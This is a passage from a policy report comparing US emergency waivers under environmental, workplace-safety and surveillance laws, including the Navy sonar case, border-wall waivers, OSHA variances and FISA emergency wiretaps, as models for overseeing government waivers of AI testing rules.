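Environmental and community groups sued in Washington, arguing that the necessary pollution controls are already on the market. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside poorly reasoned agency decisions, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under that law. The Gulf plaintiffs may be able to challenge Hegseth's finding under the act, but the groups in Washington can't challenge Trump's determinations that way. They have to show that he exceeded the power Congress gave him.

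| | Endangered Species Act, section 7(j) | Clean Air Act, section 112(i)(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the finding | Secretary of Defense | President |
| What they must find | Exemption is necessary for national security | Technology is unavailable, and exemption is in the national security interest |
| Scope | Any agency action, which in 2026 meant a whole regional program | Individual plants, more than 150 of them in 2025 |
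| Opponent heard before the decision | None required | None required |
| End date | None | Two years, renewable |

The Clean Air Act is better worded than section 7(j). An engineer can check whether a pollution control is available, much as one could check OMB's first ground for an AI waiver, that compliance would increase overall risk. But nobody had to check availability before the exemptions took effect. EPA invited requests from the companies and did not ask the people living near the plants for their views. Under section 7(j), "necessary" could also be a demanding test if someone other than the Secretary applied it. An opponent could then have asked why drilling needed an exemption when the fisheries service had already found a way for it to continue.

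A clause like section 7(j) would be an even weaker check in a law on military AI. Suppose Congress wrote the senior review of autonomous weapons into law and let the Secretary of Defense waive it by finding that national security required this. In the Gulf, one department at least had to persuade another, but the command that wants the radar-hunting drone works for the Secretary who would make the finding.

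## Who decided when environmental review met urgent need?

For nearly half a century, a federal agency that could not finish an environmental review in time to respond to an emergency had to work out a substitute with a small White House office. The office has published no refusals, but it usually required the agency to do a shorter review and report back. The Homeland Security Secretary can waive the same review for a border barrier without anyone's agreement. Since November 2026, courts have also seemed unlikely to examine whether such a waiver meets the terms Congress set.

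### What the review is for

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency must write an environmental impact statement, which describes the harm and compares alternatives. The agency normally publishes a draft, takes comments, issues a final version and waits before it decides. If it doesn't know whether the effects will be significant, it can first write a shorter environmental assessment and stop there if it finds no significant effects.

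NEPA allows an agency to proceed with a harmful project once it has honestly described the damage. It resembles OMB's testing requirement more closely than the Endangered Species Act does, because the agency's main duty is to learn something before it acts. But the public can sue to enforce NEPA, and a judge can halt a project until the agency has completed the required review.

Noe, Viola and colleagues (2025) write in *DOI Implements Unprecedented 14-Day NEPA Review Process Under National Energy Emergency EO* that an environmental assessment usually takes up to a year or more, and a full environmental impact statement about two years.

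### Alternative arrangements

NEPA also created the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that wrote the government-wide rules for these reviews in 1978. Under the emergency rule, an agency that had to act without following the usual rules "should consult with the Council about alternative arrangements", according to the Council's *Emergency Alternative Arrangements Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2005). The arrangements could cover only what was necessary to control the emergency's immediate impacts, and ordinary review still applied to everything else. The last version of the rule, reproduced in the Department of Energy's *Special Environmental Analyses*, changed "should" to "shall" and stated that the arrangements did not waive NEPA itself.

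The Council on Environmental Quality's *Emergencies and NEPA* tells agencies not to delay immediate action to protect lives or valuable resources. An agency needed to consult the council only if it judged that its response would have significant environmental effects, much as agencies now decide for themselves whether their AI is high-impact.

Council on Environmental Quality's *Alternative Arrangements for Emergency Actions with Significant Effects* (2025) lists 49 cases between September 1980 and June 2025, and the council has since added one from August 2025. That is about one a year, probably because agencies could handle most emergencies with an assessment or no review at all. Four of the cases show what the council asked for and how quickly it answered:

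| Emergency | Time to an answer | What the agency had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Extra flights from an Air Force base in Massachusetts before and during the Gulf War, 1990–91 | About four months | Assess the effects within 30 days, take public comments, monitor and publish the results |
| Lowering a Kentucky lake to keep its dam from breaking, 2007 | Nine days | Record the alternatives and likely effects, then begin a longer review |
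| Evacuation road around a lava flow in Hawaii, 2014 | Three days | Report monitoring results, and review the road's future once the emergency ended |
| Moving F-22 pilot training after Hurricane Michael, 2018 | Same day | Assess the effects within 30 days, take public comments, and write a full statement before any permanent move |

The answer on the Massachusetts flights came in March 1991, weeks after the ceasefire. In the other three cases the council was fast enough to be useful, and the disaster agency could probably have gotten an answer before its storm arrived.

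The council also reviewed a secret mission in which the government flew 55,000 pounds of nuclear material and other sensitive equipment out of Libya in January 2004. The Energy Department briefed the council beforehand and relied partly on an existing classified study of a similar operation. The government published a notice that March, after the material had arrived. This is one case, but it counts against Posner's argument that secrecy should keep outsiders away from such decisions. The council could review the plan because its staff work for the president and can see classified papers.

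The council interpreted "emergency" broadly from the start. In the first case on the list, from September 1980, Detroit asked to use federally guaranteed loans to clear land for a General Motors plant. The company had threatened to build elsewhere unless the city delivered a site by May 1981. The council agreed within days, provided that the city reduced the damage and demolished nothing before consulting the federal historic preservation council. A court upheld the arrangement, as courts did in at least two later cases.

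Consultation seems to have changed how agencies acted more often than whether they acted. The council's list of arrangements includes no outright refusal, but a refusal might not appear on such a list, and an agency that was discouraged by phone may never have made a formal request. When officials sprayed the pesticide malathion over Los Angeles in 1990 to stop a fruit fly infestation, they had to monitor the effects, send the council monthly reports and keep working on the full review. By contrast, a chief AI officer who waives testing under OMB's memorandum does not have to replace it with anything.

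### Reviews in 28 days

In January 2025 President Trump declared a national energy emergency and told the council to withdraw its NEPA rules. The council withdrew them, including the emergency rule. According to Mondaq's *Department of the Interior to Adopt Expedited NEPA Permitting Procedures*, the Interior Department now relies on its own rule, which lets officials act before a review in an emergency but requires them to consult the council if the action would need an impact statement. The council still invites agencies to consult it, even though the government-wide rule that created the practice is gone.

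On April 23, 2025, Interior asked for arrangements for energy projects, and the council approved them the same day. The Department of the Interior (2025) announced that reviews that had taken several years would now take at most 28 days. Officials have about 14 days for an assessment and 28 for a full statement. They do not have to publish a draft, take comments on it, or wait between the final statement and the decision. Interior sought no public comment on the new procedures either, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Interior Released Emergency Permitting Procedures for Fossil Fuel and Critical Minerals Projects*, and a coalition of states challenged the emergency declaration in court that May.

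The Agriculture Department got its own arrangement in June, three days after asking, and kept a 10-day comment period on drafts. The Energy Department got one in August, a day after asking. It must finish each statement within 28 days of announcing it, and it expects to give the public about 10 business days to comment.

Earlier arrangements nearly always concerned one event in one place. Even the broadest, for rebuilding New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, covered a single metropolitan area. The 2025 arrangements cover whole classes of project across the country, and the council's list gives no end date for them. They seem unlikely to have met the old rule limiting arrangements to immediate impacts, since a new oil lease may not produce anything for years.

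There is a case for the short deadlines, since two years is a long time to study a pipeline and Interior still has to write the statement and consult the council on which projects qualify. But a draft lets outsiders find mistakes, such as an unmapped well or a wrong traffic estimate, while the agency can still easily correct them. The council also approved Interior's request on the day it arrived. Interior could not direct the council, so by that measure the council was independent, but the president who had declared the emergency could direct both.

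### The Navy's sonar exercises

The council's most contested decision concerned 14 Navy exercises off Southern California. InforMEA's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) notes that the Navy planned to run them through January 2009. Ships practiced finding submarines with mid-frequency active sonar, which sends out loud pulses of sound and picks up the echoes. Justia's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008) describes this sonar as the most effective way to find submerged submarines within torpedo range. Modern diesel-electric submarines run almost silently, so crews can't rely on listening for them.

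At least 37 species of marine mammal live in those waters. Environmental groups led by NRDC argued that the sonar seriously injures these animals and causes whales to strand on beaches. The Navy replied that it had trained there for 40 years without one documented sonar injury to a marine mammal, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.*

The Navy wrote an assessment in February 2007 instead of a full impact statement. Its models predicted about 170,000 disturbances of marine mammals over two years, such as interrupted feeding, including roughly 8,000 cases of temporary hearing loss. The Navy also counted 564 injuries, 16 of them to dolphins. The rest were to beaked whales. The models predicted that the sonar would only disturb these whales, but the Navy classed them as injured because nobody knew much about how sonar affects them. By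 this cautious count, there would be 436 injuries in a population of about 1,121 whales. The Navy nevertheless concluded that the exercises would have no significant impact, so it did not have to write the full statement.

In January 2007 the Deputy Secretary of Defense exempted the Navy's sonar exercises from the Marine Mammal Protection Act for two years. The exemption required ships to post lookouts, reduce sonar power if a marine mammal came within 1,000 yards, and shut the sonar off if one came within 200 yards.

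NRDC sued, and Judge Florence-Marie Cooper in Los Angeles found that the Navy had probably violated both NEPA and the Coastal Zone Management Act, which requires federal activities to respect state coastal programs as far as practicable. In August 2007 she banned the sonar from the remaining exercises. The Ninth Circuit thought a complete ban went too far and told her to write conditions instead, which she did in January 2008. In the Supreme Court, the Navy did not contest four of the conditions, which required it to keep the sonar at least 12 miles from the coast, watch more carefully for animals, and restrict both sonar in narrow channels and sonar lowered from helicopters.

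It did contest the other two. One required ships to shut off the sonar whenever they saw a marine mammal within 2,200 yards, as Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court to lower courts* (2008) describes. The other required them to cut sonar power by about three-quarters in "surface ducting" conditions, when layers of water at different temperatures carry sound unusually far.

### Two exemptions in one day

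The Navy applied to the council on January 10 and 11 and received two exemptions on January 15. President Bush exempted the exercises from the coastal law, which lets a president exempt an activity after a court has ruled against it, if he finds the activity to be in the "paramount interest of the United States". The council granted alternative arrangements under NEPA, which let the Navy continue training under its own precautions while it prepared a full statement. The council also required the Navy to notify the public, do research and report.

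The council treated the court order itself as the emergency. It reasoned that Cooper's conditions created an unreasonable risk that the Navy could not train its aircraft carrier strike groups and certify them as ready. That reasoning would let almost any agency that lost a NEPA case go to the council for relief. The Navy had also planned the exercises well in advance and could have started the full statement earlier, so it had partly created its own urgency, as the disaster agency had before a hurricane season it knew was coming.

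The second office added little here. In five days it approved essentially the same precautions Cooper had already found inadequate, and it had no trial-like process for testing the Navy's account. Cooper refused to lift her conditions, and the Ninth Circuit upheld her in February because it seriously doubted that a foreseeable training schedule could be an emergency. But the court eased the two contested conditions while the Navy went to the Supreme Court. At critical points in an exercise, for example, ships could lower the sonar's power in steps as an animal came closer instead of shutting it off at 2,200 yards.

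On November 12, 2008, the Supreme Court removed the two conditions. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for five justices that plaintiffs seeking such an order must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. He added that even if NRDC had shown likely harm, the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed it. He did not decide whether the Navy had violated NEPA or whether the council could treat a court order as an emergency.

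Justice Breyer agreed that Cooper had not justified the two conditions but would have kept the Ninth Circuit's milder versions until the Navy finished its statement. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Souter, would have upheld the order. She argued that the Navy should have asked Congress for relief, because the council had no authority to change what NEPA requires.

### Did the conditions impair the training?

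The judges were mostly guessing about how the restrictions would affect training. The Ninth Circuit had called the Navy's fears speculative because the Navy had never trained under such rules. Roberts answered that almost every injunction imposes untried rules, and that the Navy did not have to wait until it had failed to train its forces before seeking relief from the injunction.

The argument about the shutdown distance depended on numbers that nobody had. Increasing the radius from 200 to 2,200 yards makes the shutdown zone 121 times larger. The Ninth Circuit pointed out that crews rarely saw marine mammals during exercises, so even a much larger zone might cause few extra shutdowns. Senior officers replied that an exercise can take days to develop, and one shutdown at the wrong moment could waste those days. Both could be right, so a judge would need to know how often lookouts saw an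 animal between 200 and 2,200 yards away and how much training was lost in each shutdown.

Roberts had the better argument on surface ducting. The Ninth Circuit thought the power limit would do little harm because the conditions are rare and the Navy had certified strike groups that had never trained in them. But enemy submarines can hide in those conditions, and because they are rare, crews need to train in them when they occur.

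The Navy kept training throughout the case because the Ninth Circuit had quickly suspended Cooper's complete ban. The four uncontested conditions are better evidence that courts can restrict an urgent activity without seriously hampering it. One sets a fixed distance from the coast, which planners can mark on a chart months ahead. The two conditions the Navy contested could interrupt a crew without warning during a hunt.

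The Navy eventually accepted predictable limits. In December 2008 it settled a broader NRDC lawsuit over its sonar training around the world, agreeing to spend $14.75 million on marine mammal research and complete environmental reviews for its training ranges. It accepted no new restrictions on how ships used sonar. In 2015, after a federal judge in Hawaii ruled that the government had unlawfully approved later Pacific exercises, the Navy agreed in a settlement to restrict sonar and explosives in particular whale and dolphin habitats off Hawaii and Southern California through 2018.

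The Navy accepted these limits seven years after the Supreme Court's ruling, and only after losing again in court. But they suggest that the Navy could protect some habitat and still train its crews, at least when it had time to plan around the restrictions. Similarly, a reviewer who doubted the disaster agency's rescue software might bar it in advance from neighborhoods with poor flood maps, which would disrupt dispatchers less than an order to switch it off during the storm.

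### Waiving any law for a border barrier

Congress dealt with urgent need differently at the border. Section 102(c) of the Illegal Immigration Reform and Immigrant Responsibility Act of 1996, which Congress broadened in 2005, gives the Homeland Security Secretary the waiver power that Barron and Rakoff criticized. The Secretary judges which waivers are necessary and does not have to consult an office like the council or do a shorter review instead.

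A waiver takes effect when the Secretary publishes it. Opponents then have 60 days to sue and can raise only constitutional claims. If they lose, they can ask only the Supreme Court to hear an appeal.

Secretaries used the power under Presidents George W. Bush, Trump and Biden, but no published total of waivers since 2005 could be found. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's records and the list in AILA's *DHS Issues Nine Waivers for Border Wall* together show at least 19 waivers between April 2025 and June 2026. The Secretary issued nine of them on October 15, 2025, for stretches of the border from California to Texas.

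One waiver can set aside dozens of laws. In December 2025, the Secretary of Homeland Security waived 30 laws for border wall projects in Laredo, Texas, including NEPA, the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Waives Statutory Requirements to Expedite Border Wall Projects in Laredo, Texas*. The project also recorded an August 2025 waiver for the Rio Grande Valley that covered 31 laws and allowed construction across 13 wildlife refuges.

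In a Federal Register notice (2025), the Secretary cited a law that defines "operational control" of the border as the prevention of all unlawful entries. No government is likely to achieve that, so the stated need to build faster will probably never end.

Before 2026, courts in California, Texas and Washington had rejected constitutional challenges to these waivers, and the Supreme Court had repeatedly declined to hear appeals. Opponents have come closest to winning in a dispute over the Big Bend region of Texas, where the Secretary issued waivers in February and June 2026. The act's section on barriers concerns areas "of high illegal entry", but ABC News' *Supreme Court lifts pause on border construction in Big Bend, Texas* (2026) reported that only about 1 percent of encounters with migrants happen in Big Bend.

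A local church preservation group, the Center for Biological Diversity and a river guide sued on April 16, 58 days after the first waiver. In October Judge Kathleen Cardone stopped construction. She held that the Secretary could waive laws only for areas of high illegal entry, and that counting Big Bend as such an area would make Congress's limit meaningless, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Waives Statutory Requirements to Expedite Border Wall Projects in Big Bend* (2026).

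The Supreme Court suspended Cardone's order on November 9 by eight votes to one. Silverman (2026), in *Ketanji Brown Jackson breaks with SCOTUS on Big Bend border wall build*, reported that the majority thought the government "exceedingly likely to prevail" on whether Cardone could hear the case. The plaintiffs had relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires officials to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great consequence. The majority held that this was an argument about what a statute means, not a constitutional claim, and that Congress had barred courts from hearing such arguments. The suspension is not a final ruling, and it will end automatically if the justices decline to hear the case.

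If this reasoning holds, a Secretary could declare a stretch of desert with few illegal crossings an area of high illegal entry, and no court could correct the mistake. Justice Jackson dissented without explaining why.

Public pressure has moved the government more than the lawsuits have. In May, after Texans of both parties objected, officials dropped plans for a steel wall inside Big Bend National Park but kept plans for vehicle barriers, patrol roads and surveillance technology. When heavy machinery arrived in the park in August, further protests led Customs and Border Protection, the agency building the barriers, to pause work there until September 30.

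The agency told the justices that Cardone's order was costing nearly $500,000 a day. The order lasted 38 days, so it cost at most about $19 million, roughly 1 percent of the $1.7 billion construction contract for the region. The majority also counted the delay to border security, which is harder to measure in dollars, but the sector has long had the fewest apprehensions on the southern border. If the plaintiffs eventually win, the government will have lost that money and some time, but nobody can restore a canyon wall that a contractor has dynamited.

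## Who decided when workplace safety rules met urgent need?

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an employer that wants to depart from a safety rule has to persuade the Labor Department, which has no stake in the employer's work. The employer must nearly always show that its workers will be just as safe without the rule, and the department refuses most of the dozen or so requests it gets each year. But the act has no quick procedure for emergencies. At the World Trade Center in 2001, the department granted no exemptions but chose not to enforce its rules on the site.

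### Four kinds of variance

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, writes and enforces rules on hazards such as unguarded machines, falls and lead dust. It calls its case-by-case exemptions variances, and sections 6 and 16 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act authorize the main types.

An employer that cannot meet a new rule by its starting date can apply to OSHA for a temporary variance. It must apply before that date and show that it can't get the staff, materials or equipment, or can't finish construction in time. OSHA does not accept cost as a reason. The employer must also be taking every available step to protect its workers and have a program for complying as soon as practicable. According to section 6 in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, the variance lasts a year at most, and OSHA can renew it twice. OMB's old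 extensions for late agencies worked in much the same way.

A permanent variance lets an employer replace the method an OSHA rule requires with its own if the workplace will be "as safe and healthful" as it would be under the rule. The employer has to prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not.

An experimental variance lets an employer test a new safety technique. Each worker who takes part must sign a statement that they are doing so voluntarily, and can leave at any time. OMB's opt-out condition for AI pilots is weaker than these requirements.

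Section 16 offers the only outright exemption. The Secretary of Labor may exempt an employer from any part of the act when this is "necessary and proper to avoid serious impairment of the national defense". As printed in OSHA's *Variations, Tolerances, and Exemptions*, the section seems to require notice and a chance for a hearing before any exemption, yet it also limits exemptions granted without them to six months. In practice, an applicant must explain how it told its workers about the application, and OSHA can issue an interim order that lasts until it decides.

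The Endangered Species Act lets the Secretary of Defense decide whether national security requires an exemption, but under section 16 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, an official outside the Defense Department judges the military need. That official knows less about defense and may well defer to the Pentagon. There is little evidence on whether this happens, because requests seem to be very rare. OSHA's *Denied and Withdrawn Variance Applications for 1995-2017* lists only one such request, from Boeing, which wanted to test and service live electrical equipment in Alaska. Boeing withdrew the request in 2004 after it found a way to comply.

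The Department of Energy has a similar national defense variance for contractors at its own sites, but it handles the requests itself, so it judges the needs of its own mission.

### One application, step by step

Ballard Marine Construction applied for a permanent variance for the Bay Park tunnel in New York. Workers sometimes have to enter compressed air at the front of a tunnel-boring machine, and the company wanted to use newer decompression methods than OSHA's rules prescribe.

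An employer in this position has to give a copy of the application to its workers' representative, post a summary where it normally posts notices, and tell workers they can ask for a hearing. The application describes the alternative method and the evidence that it is as safe as the required one.

OSHA staff check that the application is complete and can give the employer 30 days to supply what is missing. A team from several OSHA offices then reviews the method. If the team is satisfied, OSHA publishes a notice with its preliminary finding and asks for public comments. Under OSHA's *Variance Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (2024), affected workers, employers and state agencies may also request a hearing at this stage.

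The employer can ask for an interim order that lets it use its method before OSHA makes a final decision. If the employer is seeking a permanent variance, OSHA issues the interim order only after finding that the method protects workers at least as well as the rule. OSHA's *Ballard Marine Construction Bay Park Conveyance Tunnel Project; Application for Permanent Variance* (2023) announced the application and the interim order together in August, and its *Ballard Marine Construction Bay Park Conveyance Tunnel Project; Grant of Permanent Variance* (2024) followed about six months later. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency usually takes about a year to grant a variance and six weeks to reject a plainly faulty application.

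An employer granted a variance must follow its conditions or return to the original rule. After six months, workers can ask OSHA to change or revoke the variance. If OSHA denies a request, the employer must post the denial where workers can see it, and OSHA's policy is to request an inspection within 30 days to check that the employer is following the rule. Applying therefore carries some risk, which probably discourages careless requests and may also discourage some honest ones.

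### Requests and refusals

OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Act Variance Regulations* (2025) estimates that the agency receives about 12 applications a year, sends 11 denial letters and takes one application forward to publication. These are rounded figures from a paperwork filing, but they fit the published record. OSHA's *Authorization To Open Dockets of Denied Variance Applications for Public Access* (2016) mentions about 200 denied applications from 1995 through 2010. Roughly 40 of the entries for those years come from one day in June 2008, when diving companies and their trade association withdrew nearly identical requests to work without a decompression chamber on site.

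Many applications failed because the form was incomplete, the site was under a state's jurisdiction, or OSHA had already accepted the employer's method. Others failed because the employer offered nothing in place of the rule. A diving company in Puerto Rico wanted to use scuba teams of two instead of three, and Costco wanted to let workers put their fingers through the slats of a baling machine to feed in wire. OSHA denied both because they were requests for an exemption.

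*OSHA Publishes New Information on Its Variance Procedures*, a law firm's article in Workforce Bulletin, treats the low number of grants as a sign that OSHA is too rigid. The firm found that virtually all of the variances OSHA had granted allowed the same kind of rope-guided hoist for work on chimneys, so amending one rule would have made most of them unnecessary. That is a fair complaint about an outdated rule, but it is harder to know whether OSHA wrongly refused other methods that were just as safe. The agency spends about 80 hours on each technical review but relies mostly on what employers send it, since by its own estimate it visits an applicant's site only about once every four years.

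### Would an equivalence test work for AI?

Under OSHA's approach, the disaster agency would have to propose a substitute for the tests it skipped. An OMB waiver does not require a substitute. The agency might run the software alongside manual dispatch, have a dispatcher confirm every assignment, and use the software only where flood maps are reliable. It would then have to show that residents would be as safe as with a fully tested system. Senator Slotkin's bill on autonomous weapons uses a similar idea, with the error rate of trained humans as the benchmark.

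Judging whether a substitute is equivalent is easier for a guardrail than for a testing rule. A guardrail prevents falls, and an engineer can estimate whether a harness prevents as many. A test protects people by showing how often a system fails, so a substitute would have to show about as much. Confirming each assignment might catch some mistakes, but the agency would still not know in advance how many to expect.

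OSHA also refuses variances from "performance" standards, because these set only a result and already let the employer choose the method. Much of OMB's memorandum, including its testing requirement, works the same way. An agency that still cannot comply usually has no equivalent to offer, so it is really asking for an exemption, and an OSHA-style reviewer would refuse. Refusing would be sensible in March, but four days before a hurricane it could lead to deaths if manual dispatch is slow enough.

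The workers' right to be heard would transfer more easily, though not to everyone affected. An employer knows who its workers are and where they read notices, and a union can speak for them. The disaster agency could notify county governments and publish its proposed substitute before hurricane season. Residents might then point out that the flood maps miss a new housing development, but the command could hardly notify the people its targeting aid might harm.

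### When the government is the employer

Congress left federal, state and local government employers out of the act's ordinary coverage, but it required federal agencies to have safety programs. In *Executive Order 12196* (1980), President Carter told agency heads to run these programs and follow OSHA's rules. An agency head who wants to follow a different rule, which OSHA calls an alternate standard, must justify it to the Secretary of Labor. Under the regulations, the Secretary can approve it only if it gives workers "equivalent or greater protection", and the request must describe how the agency will protect them while it waits for an answer.

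The agency that wants to depart from the rule therefore does not decide whether it may, and neither its mission nor an emergency lowers the standard it must meet. When the National Park Service wanted to run historic machines without guards in West Virginia, OSHA rejected its variance application in 2004 and told it to apply for an alternate standard. NASA asked for alternate standards in 1976 and 1981, according to a letter from OSHA (1989), and received one for its divers in June 2021. But a federal agency's alternate standard does not cover its contractors, so one NASA contractor had to apply separately for a variance on the same terms, as OSHA's *KBR Wyle Services, LLC; Application for Permanent Variance and Interim Order* (2023) shows. An AI vendor in that position could not rely on its customer's waiver.

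The Labor Department has limited power over other agencies. If its inspectors find a violation, they report it to the head of the agency with recommendations. If the Secretary of Labor and the agency head can't agree, the Secretary takes the disagreement to the president. The president can also fire the Secretary, and could change much of this system without Congress because it rests on an executive order.

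Carter excluded military personnel and "uniquely military equipment, systems, and operations". The regulations, as reproduced by J. J. Keller, define that phrase to cover the design of weapons such as tanks and missiles, and operations such as field maneuvers. But the Defense Department's civilian employees are still protected when they do work that also exists in private industry, such as repairing trucks or constructing buildings. An AI rule could also draw the line by the kind of work, exempting the command's targeting aid but not the software that schedules repairs at an army depot.

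### The World Trade Center recovery

Section 6 of the act gives the Secretary of Labor an emergency power to impose a stricter rule immediately if workers face grave danger from a new hazard. The Secretary has no similar power to relax a rule quickly for an emergency unrelated to national defense.

After the towers collapsed on September 11, 2001, firefighters, police officers, construction workers and volunteers spent almost nine months searching the rubble and clearing the site. Fires burned there until December, and the dust contained pulverized concrete, glass fibers and some asbestos. OSHA could normally have cited and fined private contractors whose workers did not wear respirators. It decided to advise them instead. (It had no authority over the city's firefighters and police, whose safety was the state's responsibility.)

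OSHA put staff on the site around the clock, took thousands of air samples, pointed out hazards for contractors to fix, and gave out more than 131,000 respirators. In November it signed a partnership agreement with the city, the contractors and the unions.

OSHA recorded no deaths in the recovery work and 57 injuries that kept workers off the job. Over 3.7 million hours of work, that is about 3.1 injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers, which is low for demolition. But many people had only paper masks or nothing in the first days, and most spot checks that autumn found fewer than half of the workers on the pile wearing respirators, though no continuous count exists.

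Three large studies measured the illness that followed:

- Herbert and colleagues (2006) examined 9,442 responders in a voluntary screening program led by Mount Sinai, a New York hospital. Of these, 69 percent reported new or worse respiratory symptoms during the work. Among those who had never smoked, 27 percent had abnormal breathing tests, against 13 percent of the general population.
- Banauch and colleagues (2006) compared breathing tests of about 12,000 fire department workers from before and after the attack. In the following year they lost on average 372 milliliters of the air they could blow out in one second, about as much as 12 years of normal aging would take.
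- Wheeler and colleagues (2007) interviewed 25,748 rescue and recovery workers who had no history of asthma, and 3.6 percent said that doctors had diagnosed it since the attack. Among those who arrived on September 11, the odds of new asthma were 1.6 times as high for people who first wore a respirator a day late as for those who wore one immediately, and 3.4 times as high for people who waited 16 weeks or more.

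The fire department study is the strongest evidence of harm because it had measurements from before the attack. Sick people may have been more likely to join Mount Sinai's program, which would exaggerate its percentages. The asthma study is the only one of the three that directly addresses respirators. It relies on what people remembered two or three years later, and those who put on a respirator early may also have been more careful in other ways. Still, the steady rise in risk with delay is hard to dismiss. By September 2023, the fire department attributed 343 deaths among its members to illnesses from the site, as many as it lost on the day of the attack.

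OSHA's defenders have a reasonable case. An employer that contests a citation does not have to fix the hazard until the case ends, so on-the-spot advice could get it fixed sooner. Respirators are hot and make it hard to talk, and many rescuers were looking for friends and relatives. Fines would not have applied to the firefighters, and no inspector could have protected anyone from the dust cloud on the first morning, when some of the worst exposure occurred.

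Critics, including New York safety advocates and members of Congress, replied that these reasons stopped applying. Hope of finding survivors was gone within weeks, but OSHA continued to advise rather than enforce until the site closed at the end of May 2002. Critics also pointed to the Pentagon, where supervisors enforced the use of protective equipment more strictly, although that site was much smaller and easier to control. The low injury rate does not refute the critics' argument, because it covers injuries such as falls and crushed hands, which show up the same day, while the lung disease took months or years to appear.

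The critics are probably right about the later months. Nobody can say how much enforcement would have reduced illness, because the studies can't separate the effects of the first two days' dust from the effects of what people breathed in January. But by January the work was a demolition job with a known hazard, and OSHA had respirators, air samples and staff on site.

OSHA never formally exempted the contractors. Its standards still applied on paper, and it was open about its advisory role. But a contractor whose crew worked without respirators faced much the same consequences as one with an exemption, and it did not have to meet any test. To get a permanent variance, it would have had to explain how else it would protect the workers' lungs. If OSHA had treated the recovery as a matter of national defense, it could have granted a section 16 exemption, but even that would have reached its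 six-month limit in March 2002, with more than two months of work left. To extend it, OSHA would have had to notify the workers and offer them a hearing. The fire department had been testing its members' lungs since October, so its doctors would have had findings to report.

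## What can courts and legislatures do about a waiver?

A court can refuse a waiver beforehand only if the law makes the agency ask the court for it. If an official can grant the waiver alone, a judge will see it only when someone sues, and most people affected by an AI waiver would have trouble suing. Congress can cancel a waiver by passing a law, but it has rarely ended presidential emergencies that way.

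### Asking a judge within seven days

The United States already has a court that rules on urgent secret operations after they begin. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the government normally needs a judge's order to wiretap someone in the country for foreign intelligence. The Chief Justice chooses 11 federal trial judges for this court, at least three of whom must live within 20 miles of Washington. The judges work in secret and read classified files.

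Suppose the FBI learns at midnight that a foreign agent will call a contact within the hour. The Attorney General can authorize a wiretap immediately if there is an emergency and the facts would support a court order, but must inform a judge and apply for the order within seven days. According to the act's text on CustomsMobile, the wiretap must stop when the FBI has the information it wanted, when the judge refuses the order, or after seven days, whichever comes first.

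If the government gathers information and no order follows, it can't use that information in a trial, hearing or other official proceeding. It also can't use information about Americans in any other way without their consent, unless the Attorney General approves because the information points to a threat of death or serious injury.

Congress originally gave the Attorney General 24 hours, the same limit the EU now sets for police using live facial recognition. Congress extended the limit to 72 hours after September 11 and to seven days in 2008.

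A similar rule for AI would let the disaster agency start its rescue system today. The permission would end after a week unless a judge extended it, whereas an OMB waiver continues until someone revokes it or the chief AI officer fails to reaffirm it. But the FISA penalty works because the government often wants to use the recordings later. The disaster agency wants only the dispatches, which it would already have by day seven. An AI law would need a different penalty, such as barring an agency for a year from starting before a judge approves if a judge finds that its emergency was not real.

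A judge reviewing waivers would also have to answer a different question. Under FISA, the judge decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent (OpenJurist, *50 USC 1805*). Judges apply probable cause to search warrants every day, but they have no similar experience estimating how often an untested drone would mistake a bus for a radar truck.

### How often the court refuses

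The Justice Department (2026) reported to Congress that it filed 254 final applications in 2025. The court approved all 250 that requested electronic surveillance, eight of them with changes. These figures suggest that the court approves applications with little scrutiny.

The court's own count is less lopsided because it starts from the drafts that the government normally submits a week early. The government can rewrite or withdraw a draft after hearing the judge's concerns, so few refusals appear among the final applications. Of 257 drafts, the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely. The judges therefore changed or refused about two drafts in five, although the figures don't show how much the changes mattered.

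Neither count separates emergency applications from ordinary ones, so we can't tell from them how often the Attorney General started a wiretap that a judge later refused. That number would matter most for an AI rule of the same kind.

### Only the government speaks

The main criticism of the court is that only the government appears before it. The target doesn't know about the case, so nobody points out what the application omits. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Judges had approved the first application and three renewals.

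Congress had already tried to answer the criticism in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The court must now consider appointing an outside adviser, or amicus, when a case raises a new or significant legal question. The act also requires the government to review the court's important opinions for public release, and it requires the courts to publish yearly figures. These figures and the number of advisers appointed appear in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*.

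These reforms did not help in the Page case because the errors were factual and the application looked routine. An AI waiver would also raise mostly questions of fact, so the court would need an engineer with a security clearance who could ask the command for its test data and notice, for instance, that it had tested the targeting aid only in good weather. The engineer would have to take part in ordinary cases, which would cost more than appointing a lawyer for an occasional difficult legal question.

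### Why most waivers never reach a judge

None of the U.S. AI rules discussed so far requires an agency to get a court's permission for a waiver. People who object have to ask for judicial review afterward, and they face several obstacles.

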